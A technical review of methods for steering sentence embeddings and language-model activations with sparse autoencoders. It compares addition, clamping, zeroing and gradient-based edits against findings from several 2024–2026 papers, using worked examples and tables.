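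The version that Shardlow evaluated has 4.2 million adjustable weights. On a standard test set, it lowered the average US school grade needed to read the sentences from 11.7 to 8.3, compared with 8.2 for the human simplifications. It was less successful at preserving content. On BLEURT, a learned measure of meaning and fluency, it scored 0.59 against the human versions, while a conventional rewriting model scored 0.72 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.73. On a measure of whether a system keeps the words it should keep, Shardlow's network scored 40.8 out of 100 and the other two scored about 58.

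Encoding and decoding with SONAR probably accounts for only a small part of this loss. Without an edit, it changed the reading level of sentences from the same collection by less than 0.1 of a grade, and the decoded sentences scored 0.92 on BLEURT against the originals. The squared-error training is a likelier cause. When a sentence has several good simplifications, this training pushes the network's output towards their average, which may not be the embedding of any sentence.

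SONAR uses one space for many languages, so Shardlow also applied the English-trained network to German and Spanish. SARI, a score for the words a system adds, keeps and deletes, was 37.2 for German, close to the 38.1 for English, but only 26.0 for Spanish. Some German outputs were badly wrong. A sentence saying that Google had put 17 important museums online more than a year earlier became one about more than a thousand museums, 17 years ago. Another output repeated "die Natur zu erforschen" ("to explore nature") three times.

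Shardlow did not test a fixed direction on the same sentences, so it is unclear how much adapting the edit to each sentence helps. Making the network 16 times larger reduced its prediction error by only 23%. The network also needs hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, whereas Shen and colleagues made each of their tense and sentiment vectors from 200 unpaired sentences.

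## Clamping a feature to a chosen value

Clamping sets a feature's activation to a chosen value, whatever it was before. For example, clamping a nautical feature to 2.0 gives every recipe in a set the same nautical activation. By contrast, addition moves every sentence's embedding by the same amount, even if the sentence already has plenty of the feature.

The edit has four steps:

1. Encode the embedding **x** with the SAE to get its feature activations **f**. Rebuild the embedding from them and save the residual, $\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
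2. Replace the chosen feature's activation $f_i$ with the value $v$, and leave the other activations alone.
3. Turn the altered activations back into an embedding with the SAE's decoder.
4. Add the residual **r**.

The SAE's decoder adds up feature directions weighted by their activations. Changing one activation from $f_i$ to $v$ therefore changes its output by $(v-f_i)$ times that feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the result is

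$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (v-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} + (v-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping is addition with a strength that depends on the source sentence's activation. For $v=2.0$, a sentence with an activation of 0.3 moves by 1.7**d**, and a sentence at 1.8 moves by 0.2**d**. A sentence at 2.6 moves by −0.6**d** and should become less nautical.

Clamping comes from work on the hidden states of language models. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, attributes it to Anthropic and sets $v$ to a multiple of the feature's largest recorded activation. It also tests a version that raises activations below the target but never lowers those above it. This version did not steer significantly better or worse.

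Scaling by the largest activation is useful because features have very different ranges. In the SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues, the largest activation observed in an abstract is 0.39 for "X-ray reflection spectra" but only 0.10 for "Periodicity in astronomical data". A value of 0.2 is therefore moderate for the X-ray feature but twice the observed maximum for periodicity. Activation ranges also differ between SAEs. Lee's published edits use values from 1.0 to 2.0, but the average non-zero activation in O'Neill and colleagues' SAEs is between 0.03 and 0.14. In their tests, the edited embedding's cosine similarity to the original fell rapidly once the change exceeded 0.1.

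Lee compared clamping with addition on the passage about knowledge representation, using the nautical feature. Clamping kept more of the original, including "representation" and the mention of software, which addition lost. Lee expected clamping to be cleaner because an SAE learns to separate overlapping features. The equation gives little support for this, since both methods move the embedding along the same direction. If the passage had no nautical activation at first and both edits used a strength of 2.0, they produced the same embedding, and the difference in wording came from random sampling in Contra's decoder. Otherwise, clamping may have kept more of the text just because it was a weaker edit.

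### Keeping or dropping the residual

O'Neill and colleagues derive the same equivalence but leave out the fourth step. Raising an activation by δ and decoding gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \delta\,\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{x} + \delta\,\mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{r}$$

This method adds the edit to the SAE's reconstruction rather than to the original embedding, so even an edit of size zero changes the embedding by removing everything the SAE failed to capture.

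Dropping the residual can turn an embedding as far as a moderate edit does. O'Neill and colleagues' SAEs missed between 9% and 23% of the variance in the embeddings, depending on the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. If the residual is at right angles to the reconstruction and the SAE misses a share $u$ of an embedding's squared length, replacing the embedding with its reconstruction turns it by an angle θ with $\sin\theta=\sqrt{u}$. This angle is 17° for a share of 9% and 29° for 23%. By comparison, adding an unrelated feature at α = 0.5 turns an embedding by 27°.

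A small residual may matter too. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden states of robot-control models with SAE reconstructions, without editing any feature. At a middle layer of one model, OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, yet using its reconstructions cut the task success rate from 68% to zero. A second model, π0.5, kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tried.

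Jin and colleagues think the difference lies in the outputs. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a small error can make it choose the wrong step, and errors build up as the robot moves. A text decoder also makes a series of discrete choices, but it is unclear from this experiment whether it is as fragile. One test would be to decode the unedited reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and compare the result with the text from an ordinary round trip.

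Keeping the residual may leave part of a feature in place when the aim is to remove it, because the residual can contain some of that feature. Shrinkage makes this likely in SAEs like Lee's. If a sentence's embedding contains 1.0**d** but the SAE gives the feature an activation of 0.8, setting the activation to zero subtracts 0.8**d** and leaves 0.2**d**. Dropping the residual would remove the remaining 0.2**d**, along with other details of the sentence.

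### Setting, zeroing and scaling

Writers on steering use "clamping" for several edits that behave differently. Setting an activation to zero is clamping with $v=0$. Scaling multiplies the current activation by a factor $a$, which changes the embedding by $(a-1)f_i\mathbf{d}_i$. The table shows what multiple of **d** each edit adds to the embeddings of three sentences when the residual is kept.

| Edit | Activation 0 | Activation 0.3 | Activation 1.8 |
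|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1.0**d** | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Set to 2.0 | +2.0 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Double | 0 | +0.3 | +1.8 |

Setting the feature to a chosen value gives all three sentences the same activation and has the most effect on the sentence that lacks the feature. Doubling widens the differences between sentences, and it can't make a plain recipe nautical because the recipe's activation is zero and stays zero when doubled. Zeroing also has no effect on a sentence where the feature is inactive. In an SAE that allows 32 active features out of 12,288, zeroing a feature chosen at random would leave more than 99% of sentences unchanged.

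In Jin and colleagues' robot experiments, the effect of zeroing varied widely even among active features. In OpenVLA, zeroing one of the features most closely linked to events such as grasping lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while zeroing a random one made almost no difference. In the part of π0.5 that processes images and instructions, zeroing a single highly ranked feature lowered success by less than 3 percentage points on average. In the part that generates movements, doing the same usually cut success from 96% to almost nothing.

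Scaling a feature allows gentler changes than clamping it. Multiplying one feature in π0.5 by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task, and scaling another feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm in a second task. The robot completed every trial at that setting. Lowering a feature's activation was harder to control because the success rate fell from normal to near zero over a narrow range of scaling factors.

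### Encoding the edited embedding again

Clamping sets one feature's activation to a chosen value $v$, but the text decoder receives only the embedding made from the full list of activations. Passing the edited embedding through the SAE again tests whether the feature still has activation $v$. It may not, and the activations of other features may also have changed.

The SAE's encoder has its own vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ for each feature $j$. Before the ReLU or top-k rule, the activation depends on the dot product of $\mathbf{w}_j$ with the embedding. Adding $\delta\mathbf{d}_i$ therefore changes the input to feature $j$ by

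$$\delta\,(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The clamped feature rises by exactly δ only if $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i=1$. Other features stay the same only if their encoder vectors are at right angles to $\mathbf{d}_i$, or if the change is too small to activate them.

In one of O'Neill and colleagues' SAEs, the average cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.57. If both vectors had length 1, trying to raise an activation from 0.3 to 2.0 would raise it only to 0.3 + 1.7 × 0.57 = 1.27. A longer encoder vector could make up the shortfall, so the cosine alone doesn't determine the error.

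The two vectors differ because the decoder vector adds the feature to the embedding, while the encoder vector has to detect the feature without responding to others that overlap with it. O'Neill and colleagues found that features with close neighbours tend to have slightly less similar encoder and decoder vectors. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which also clamps features in language models, uses this distinction to explain why edits should follow the decoder's direction. An encoder vector may include whatever helps distinguish a feature from its neighbours, so adding that vector to an embedding could add more than the feature.

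Using the same vector for encoding and decoding would not prevent spillover. Suppose the directions for "US government" and "economics" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3. Raising the government feature by 1.7 would add 0.51 to the economics feature's input.

A top-k rule can cause further changes. If an SAE keeps the 32 largest activations, strongly activating a feature that was off pushes the weakest of the 32 off the list. Zeroing a feature lets another take its place. These changes may make the damage look worse than it is, because the feature that drops off the list is still present in the edited embedding, and a text decoder can still use it.

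Rescaling also changes the activations. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026), which uses an SAE to remove language identity from embeddings for multilingual search, rescales edited embeddings to length 1 before comparing them. Contra's decoder also rescales embeddings to length 1 before generating text. If a unit embedding is at right angles to **d**, clamping the feature from 0 to 2.0 adds 2.0**d**, which rescaling reduces to 0.89**d**.

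O'Neill and colleagues report that strong direct edits often activated correlated features and shifted the meaning in unintended ways. They and Lee use gradient descent to bring the re-encoded activations closer to the intended ones. A close match between the two is only indirect evidence about the text, because the SAE and the text decoder may respond differently to the same change.

### Removing a concept from a search query

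Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested zeroing on embeddings from E5, a family of models for text search. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, allowing 32 active features per sentence. It explained 92.6% of the variance in the 1,024-dimensional embeddings. A dictionary one third as large explained 91.4%, so tripling the number of features left most of the remaining variance unexplained.

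Shin and Kim's main example is the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators." The original top results were about safety, including one on workers who maintain or repair equipment. When Shin and Kim set a feature labelled "Industrial Safety" to zero, the top result fell to ninth place and sentences about other regulations rose, including one on rest breaks for drivers and one on permits for large film crews.

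The edit clearly weakened the safety theme and kept the idea of a rule that had changed or applied only to some people. Shin and Kim claim that zeroing removes a concept "without affecting other semantic components". The example doesn't establish this, because heavy machinery is also missing from the new results they list. However, the collection may have had no sentence about machinery rules that didn't mention safety.

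Shin and Kim's method also drops the residual, so the edited query loses the variance that the SAE doesn't explain (7.4% on average) as well as the safety feature. They compare the edited query with the original query and not with an unedited reconstruction, so they can't separate the effect of removing the feature from the effect of dropping the residual.

The similarity scores in their other examples suggest that this matters. For a query about a long-jump record at the Olympic trials, they zeroed a feature for jumping, and sentences about running and other records moved up. But a sentence describing Mike Powell as the world record holder in the long jump stayed in fourth place, and its similarity to the query rose from 0.8445 to 0.8495, although removing the feature should, if anything, have lowered it.

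In all three additional examples, the scores at each of the top five ranks were higher after the edit. Losing detail may have made the queries more generic and so closer to many sentences. Running the same searches with unedited reconstructions would show how much of the increase came from dropping the residual.

Some features also combine several concepts, so zeroing them can't remove just one. Shin and Kim's list includes an "Ajax" feature that activates for a Dutch football club, a British warship and a hero of the Trojan War. Zeroing it to keep football out of a search for the warship would also weaken the warship's representation. Another feature activates for both the translation software Rosetta and a school, Rosemont Elementary, which seem to share little except the first few letters of their names.

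Shin and Kim argue that their features are distinct because the average absolute cosine similarity between two feature directions is only 0.041. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average lower, at about 0.025. An average over some 75 million pairs can also hide high similarity between a feature and its few closest neighbours, where spillover is most likely. And two directions can be at right angles even if one of them represents several unrelated things, as "Ajax" does.

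The evidence for steering is four queries, each with one feature set to zero. In one, removing a bridge feature from a query about delayed construction brought up other delayed projects and changes in standards, as a precise edit should. Shin and Kim don't measure how often this happens over a random sample of queries, or how much the other activations change. They also test only search rankings, which can improve even if the edited embedding would decode into poor text.

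### Features that have no effect when edited

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that many of the features that appear most important in language models are useless for steering. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that some models produce in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

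An SAE could represent this direction with one feature. With a top-k rule, it can do equally well with several features that each point partly along the direction, as long as their other components cancel out. Each training run finds a different combination. Delisle and Tan measure a feature's importance by how much the language model's predictions worsen when they zero that feature. In the most affected models, an average of about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run.

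A small example shows why zeroing such a feature is misleading. Let **p** and **q** be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose that an SAE has the features

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = 0.5\,\mathbf{p} + 0.87\,\mathbf{q}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = 0.5\,\mathbf{p} - 0.87\,\mathbf{q}$$

With an activation of 1 each, the two directions add up to **p**, and **q** cancels. Zeroing $\mathbf{d}_2$ leaves 0.5**p** + 0.87**q**. The edit removes half of **p** and adds a large amount of **q**, which was not in the original. The model's output may change a great deal, but we learn little from this about what $\mathbf{d}_2$ represents.

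Delisle and Tan then tested whether important features could control grammar. They took a sentence with a singular or plural subject and copied in feature activations from a version whose subject had the opposite number. This is clamping with the residual kept, except that the values come from another sentence. An edit succeeded if the model switched its preference between "is" and "are", but kept its original preference when the copied activations came from a version in which only another noun had changed.

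For each model, they chose five features from the 50 most important. They then repeated the test after excluding features that point partly along the dominant direction. The table gives the percentage of successful edits. "Double" means they doubled the change in each activation.

| Model | Original ranking | Original, double | After exclusion | After exclusion, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 49.4 |
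| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 0 | 31.9 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 78.8 | 64.8 | 78.7 |

In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, the edits failed because of the choice of features. Both rankings used the same dictionary and editing formula, and a stronger edit helped only when the features were suitable. Gemma has a much weaker dominant direction, and its original ranking already worked. The exclusion didn't fix the edits in Pythia-160M. Delisle and Tan edited only the last token in that model but every token in the others, which may have contributed to the failure.

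The dominant direction can also make an SAE look more accurate than it is. If a share $s$ of the variance lies along that direction and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1-s}$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

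Sentence embeddings may have less of this problem, because sentence encoders usually pool vectors from their final layer. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the largest direction held only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recurred between training runs. But Delisle and Tan didn't test any sentence encoders, and Shin and Kim don't report how the variance of their E5 embeddings is distributed. If half of it lay along one direction that their SAE reconstructed perfectly, about 15% of the remaining variance would be unexplained, twice the overall share.

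## Optimising the embedding to match a target feature profile

Re-encoding a clamped embedding can give activations that differ from the intended ones. Lee's third method, feature gradients, instead searches for an embedding whose re-encoded activations match a target feature profile, which lists the desired value of every feature. To make a sentence nautical, the target could be the sentence's own profile with the nautical feature raised to 2.0 and the other 8,000 or so features unchanged.

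### How the search works

The search has four steps:

1. Add the feature direction to the source embedding. This gives a first version of the edited embedding **x**′.
2. Encode **x**′ with the SAE and measure how far its activations are from the target profile.
3. Calculate how this error depends on each number in **x**′, and change the numbers slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 500 times in Lee's code, and pass the result to the text decoder.

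The error is the mean squared difference between the activations $f_j(\mathbf{x}')$ and the target values $t_j$ over all *n* features:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f_j(\mathbf{x}')-t_j\big)^2$$

The search changes the embedding and keeps the SAE's weights fixed. Lee's code uses AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each number separately. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and falls to zero along a cosine curve. An AdamW step is rarely much larger than the learning rate, so each number can move by about 0.25 at most over the run. A typical number in a 1,024-dimensional embedding of length 1 is about 0.03, so the search can move the embedding far from its starting point.

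The gradient shows which way the embedding moves:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j:\,f_j(\mathbf{x}')>0}\big(f_j(\mathbf{x}')-t_j\big)\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the encoder vector of feature *j*. The embedding moves against this vector when the feature's activation is too high and along it when the activation is too low. Addition and clamping use only the decoder vector of the chosen feature. The feature gradients method starts with the same decoder vector but then corrects the result with a mixture of encoder vectors, so the final edit can point in a different direction.

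The method preserves the source only through the activations in the target profile, because the error has no term for the distance from the source embedding or for the decoded text.

### An ambiguity in the published code

Lee describes the target as the activations "we want", but the published function takes its target from an argument called `original_features`, and a comment describes the reference values as those of the text to edit. If the caller has already set the nautical entry to 2.0, the function does what Lee describes. If the list holds the source's unchanged activations, minimising the error moves the embedding back towards the source after addition has moved it away. A full run could then undo the edit, and a partial run would weaken it.

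The code alone doesn't show which list Lee used. Lee's example output still mentions ships often, which is easier to explain if the target included the wanted value. But a partial return to the source would also produce nautical text with more of the original wording. In that case, the gain in fidelity would come from a smaller edit, not from reduced interference.

### A two-feature example

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions. The feature to add has the direction (1, 0), and a related feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Each feature's activation is the dot product of the embedding with the feature's direction. The source embedding is (0, 0), so both activations start at 0. The target profile is 1 for the feature to add and 0 for the related one.

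Addition moves the embedding to (1, 0), where the activations are 1 and 0.6. To remove the 0.6, the second number *y* has to satisfy

$$0.6\times 1 + 0.8\,y = 0, \qquad y=-0.75$$

The profile matches exactly at (1, −0.75). That point is √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 from the source, whereas addition moved the embedding by only 1. Matching the target profile more closely can therefore require moving the embedding further.

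The table follows plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.5, starting from the result of addition.

| Stage | Embedding | Wanted feature | Related feature | Distance from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| After 1 step | (0.82, −0.24) | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| After 5 steps | (0.90, −0.55) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| After 10 steps | (0.97, −0.69) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
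| Exact match | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The first step weakens both features, because moving against the related direction also moves the embedding back along the wanted one. The wanted feature then recovers. Stopping after one step would give a cleaner profile and a shorter move than addition, but also a weaker edit. A fair comparison of the two methods needs to report the wanted feature's final activation.

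For two directions with cosine similarity *c*, the exact match lies 1/√(1 − *c*²) from the source, which is 1.05 for a similarity of 0.3 and 2.29 for a similarity of 0.9. Separating near-synonyms therefore takes a much longer move than separating loosely related features. The exact match also has a −0.75 component that is in neither the source nor the feature direction. The SAE in this example does not register this component, but a text decoder might.

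### When no embedding fits the profile

A third feature with the direction (0, −1) makes the target impossible to reach. At (1, −0.75), its activation is 0.75. With *x* at 1, removing the related feature requires *y* to be −0.75 or lower, but keeping the third feature off requires *y* to be zero or higher. The total error is smallest at (0.82, −0.24), where the three activations are 0.82, 0.30 and 0.24. The search therefore weakens the wanted feature somewhat to reduce interference.

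Lee's SAE has about eight times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, so conflicts like this are likely. ReLU turns any negative input into zero, so an inactive feature's input can change without affecting its output, as long as it stays negative. A small edit may therefore match its target exactly, but a larger one pushes more inactive features above zero.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, which edits the hidden states of language models, prevents the trade by making the wanted feature a fixed requirement:

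$$\min_{\mathbf{x}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{f}}\Big[\big(\mathbf{f}^\top(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{h})\big)^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{x}=\alpha,\ \ \|\mathbf{x}\|=1$$

Here **h** is the original vector, **d** is the wanted direction and **f** is the direction of another feature. All three have length 1. The edited vector **x** must have a cosine of α to **d**. Among the vectors that meet this condition, the method chooses the one with the smallest average squared change along other features. If we ignore the condition on length, this keeps the wanted feature at 1 and the other two at 0.37 and 0.29 in the three-feature example.

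Feature gradients also can't switch on an inactive feature by itself, a limitation this formula avoids. When ReLU holds a feature at zero and its target is higher, the feature adds to the error but not to the gradient, because a small change in the embedding leaves it at zero. Starting the search from the embedding produced by addition helps, since the wanted feature is then usually active already.

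Source features that the addition has switched off are a bigger problem. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0.3 and its encoder vector has a dot product of −0.2 with the nautical direction. Adding 2.0 times that direction lowers the feature's input by 0.4, to −0.1, where ReLU's output and gradient are both zero. The feature can then return only if corrections to other features happen to raise its input above zero. Feature gradients should therefore be better at removing unwanted additions than at restoring lost content.

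### Searching over the SAE's activations

O'Neill and colleagues developed a version that changes the SAE's activations and leaves the SAE's decoder to build the embedding:

$$\mathbf{h}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{h}'}\ \big\|f(g(\mathbf{h}'))-\mathbf{t}\big\|_2^2$$

The decoder *g* turns a list of activations **h**′ into an embedding, and the encoder *f* turns that embedding back into activations, which the search compares with the target **t**. The search only considers embeddings that the SAE can build, so the result contains none of the residual. Lee's version starts from the full embedding, so it initially includes the residual.

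How restricted the search is depends on which SAE activations can change. One of the SAEs has 9,216 directions in a 1,536-dimensional space. Combinations of these directions could produce almost any embedding if every activation could vary, but far fewer if only 64 features could be active.

For each abstract in their collection, O'Neill and colleagues chose a feature and a target value at random. They compared the search with setting the activation directly. Over ten steps, the error fell when the target switched on an inactive feature, but not when it switched off an active one.

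The top-k rule may explain part of this, because when one feature is zeroed another takes its place, so the search cannot reach the target profile. Switching a feature on also conflicts with the rule, but a strong new activation disturbs many other features, which leaves the search more error to remove. Zeroing a typical activation, of around 0.1 or less, disturbs the other features little.

The improvement for inactive features is a little puzzling, because O'Neill and colleagues describe a search that starts from the source's activations, where an inactive feature contributes no gradient. Either the error fell because other features moved closer to their targets, or some runs started with the wanted feature already raised.

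The test measures the same error that the search minimises. It shows that optimisation can bring the re-encoded activations closer to a target. O'Neill and colleagues didn't decode the embeddings, so they have no evidence on whether the text improved.

### One passage edited three ways

Lee used all three methods to make the passage about knowledge representation nautical. The original ends with a hope of helping people "become clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers". The table shows a fragment from each sentence of the edited versions, and how many of the original's 20 content words (which exclude words like "the" and "more") survive unchanged.

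| Method | First sentence | Second sentence | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "shipboard knowledge and understanding aided by creative work" | "navigate faster and more dreamily" | 7 |
| Clamping | "navigating under sail assisted by ship work" | "become more proficient and more brilliant navigators" | 9 |
| Feature gradients | "maritime exploration and art and human knowledge" | "become better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" | 7 |

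Lee considers the last version the most faithful in wording and sentence structure. Its ending supports this, since it changes only "clearer" to "better" and "dreamers" to "swimmers". Over the whole passage, though, feature gradients kept no more of the original's content words than addition did, and clamping kept the most. All three versions lost "machine", "language" and "interfaces" and turned a first-person author into a woman. Lee doesn't show how the unedited passage decodes, so some of these losses may come from encoding and decoding alone.

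The first two rows may differ only because clamping made a weaker edit or because of random sampling in Contra's decoder.

Lee also gives a fourth nautical version, at a strength of 2.0, without naming its method. It is the only version that mentions computer vision. If it came from one of the same three methods with the same settings, that method produced two quite different texts. The apparent advantage of feature gradients could also come from variation between runs. Decoding each edited embedding many times would show whether the texts vary more between methods than between runs of the same method.

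### Broad topics and specific words

Lee's rule of thumb, based on hundreds of edits but no systematic study, is to use addition for broad features such as topic, voice and style, and feature gradients for narrow changes such as adding a particular word or number.

Lee tentatively suggests that a broad change needs many related features to rise together. In the two-feature example, if the wanted feature is "nautical" and the related one is "ships", the extra 0.6 from addition is useful, but the search would remove it. The same increase would be a mistake if the wanted feature were the number 12 and the related one were the number 13. By this explanation, addition should have suited the nautical edit, yet Lee uses that edit to show the advantages of feature gradients.

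*Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives some support for the explanation, based on language models. Steering a feature whose direction has many close neighbours also strengthens those neighbours. When they share the target behaviour, producing it takes a smaller push than it would with an isolated feature.

O'Neill and colleagues grouped features into families, each with a broad parent feature and narrower ones that tend to activate with it. They then raised or lowered whole families in search queries and had a language model identify from the search results which topic had changed. Changing a family worked about as well as changing a single feature. Lowering a family worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, but raising one did not. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that strengthening a general concept may not require all of its narrower features.

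### Matching activations and changing text

Feature gradients assumes that an embedding with the right activations will decode into the right text. Two results from language models cast doubt on this.

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) uses a linear formula, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}=\mathbf{s}M+\mathbf{b}$, to estimate how a steering vector **s** changes a model's SAE features. The matrix *M* holds the vector's estimated effects, and **b** holds changes that occur regardless of the vector. The pseudoinverse of *M* can then be used to find the vector whose predicted effects are closest to a target. This method closely resembles feature gradients, but its formula predicts effects on the model's features and can be solved directly.

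A simpler rule than the pseudoinverse takes the column of *M* for the target feature and subtracts a correction for **b**, after scaling both. It had a higher steering score on all nine goals tested, averaging 0.36 compared with 0.12 for the pseudoinverse. For text about London, the scores were 0.54 and 0.07. An exact solution may depend on small differences between estimated effects, where errors in the estimates matter most.

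How well steering works also depends on which features are chosen. Each SAE feature in a language model directly promotes certain words. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives a feature a high input score if it activates on text that matches those words, and a high output score if strengthening it makes the model generate such text. In tests on Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered much better, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the goal.

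A target profile specifies only the feature activations that the SAE's encoder should measure in an embedding. If those activations don't reliably predict what the decoded text will say, a search could match the target value for a nautical feature exactly and still produce text that rarely mentions ships.

### Moving towards the average of a class

The target can be an edited copy of the source's profile or the average activations of many examples of one kind of text. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025), in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, used the second approach to change the style of feedback that a small language model, Phi-3-mini, writes about code.

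Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas worked on the model's query vectors, which determine what information each token draws from other tokens. They trained a separate SAE for each of the parallel parts, called heads, that compute these vectors in layer 15, expanding each head's 96 numbers into 512 features. Their dataset had 3,000 items of feedback on C++ exercises, all written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The items covered the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills used in education: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create.

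For each level *k*, they averaged the SAE activations of its examples to get a class centre $\mathbf{c}_k$. To steer a response with activations **z** towards level *T*, they increased

$$P_T(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{\exp(-\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_T\|^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{c}_k\|^2)}$$

by repeated gradient steps. This number is close to 1 when the activations are much nearer to the target centre than to any other. The squared distances follow the later version of the method, and with them the gradient simplifies to

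$$\nabla_{\mathbf{z}}\log P_T = 2\sum_k P_k\,(\mathbf{c}_T-\mathbf{c}_k)$$

Each step therefore adds a weighted mixture of differences between class averages. With two classes, the direction is always the mean difference that addition uses, and the gradient only determines how far to move. With six classes, the mixture depends on which centres are closest. The steps shrink as $P_T$ approaches 1, so the activations don't have to reach the target centre.

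Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas found that replacing the activations directly with the target centre made the outputs less varied. Gradient steps keep more of the source, probably because the formula changes the activations only along differences between class centres, while direct replacement discards everything specific to the response.

The centres were a rough guide to style. With 300 examples per class and the sparsity setting used for steering, the nearest centre was correct 37.7% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance. The weakest sparsity penalty scored higher, at 43.1%, although Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas write that more sparsity generally separated the levels better.

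*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) added comparisons with other methods and a task with exact answers, in which a model reads a map and writes the shortest, safest (next to the fewest walls) or longest route, as instructed. An invalid route counts as a failure. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rates on the maps, where it was one of three models, and the share of Phi-3-mini's feedback that GPT-4o assigned to the intended level.

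| Method | Short (%) | Safe (%) | Long (%) | Feedback level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 29.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | – |
| Fixed direction, main hidden state | 53.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Fixed direction, sparse query features | 54.8 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 17.1 |
| Gradient steps, query vectors without an SAE | 54.0 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 21.1 |
| Gradient steps, sparse query features | 55.5 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 25.4 |
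| The same, with a penalty for leaving the source | 56.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 |

On the maps, gradient steps made little difference. A fixed direction in the same sparse features scored within one percentage point of them on all three tasks. With only about 3,000 test examples, gaps this small could be chance. The large improvement on safe routes came mainly from editing query vectors instead of the main hidden state. Gradient steps mattered more for feedback, but even the best method reached the intended level only about a quarter of the time.

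That method preserved most of the text's quality but often changed the style too little. On scales from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the method's feedback about 1.98 for fluency and 1.94 for relevance to the instructions. Scores for showing the intended level ranged from 0.13 for "remember" to 0.89 for "evaluate".

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas found that gradient steps disturbed the model less than fixed directions did on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They steered query vectors without an SAE and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, with zero meaning no change. For Qwen, gradient steps scored 0.002 and a fixed direction in the same query vectors scored 0.031. Gradient steps also scored higher on a combined measure of truthful and informative answers, at 0.74 compared with 0.71. However, the comparison gives only one result per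 method, and a weaker fixed edit would presumably also have disturbed the model less.

To test whether sparsity helps, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas trained other autoencoders with a penalty that makes activations small but seldom zero. During steering, distances to non-target classes changed 1.2 to 4.9 times as much in these autoencoders as in the sparse ones. This suggests that sparse features reduce interference, but the distances are between activations and don't measure changes in the text.

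The last row of the table adds an explicit penalty for moving away from the source:

$$\max_{\mathbf{z}}\ \log P_T(\mathbf{z})-\gamma\,\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}_0\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_0$ is the response's original list of activations, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, GPT-4o classified 73% to 80% of the feedback as "evaluate", whatever the intended level. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas explain that "evaluate" is the model's default style and that the penalty kept the search from reaching distant class centres.

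This may not be the whole explanation. Adding a fixed direction to the query vectors without an SAE barely changed the style from one target to another, and about 44% of the outputs were "evaluate". If the model normally produces "evaluate" at close to that rate, a penalty that only kept the activations near the source should have given a similar figure.

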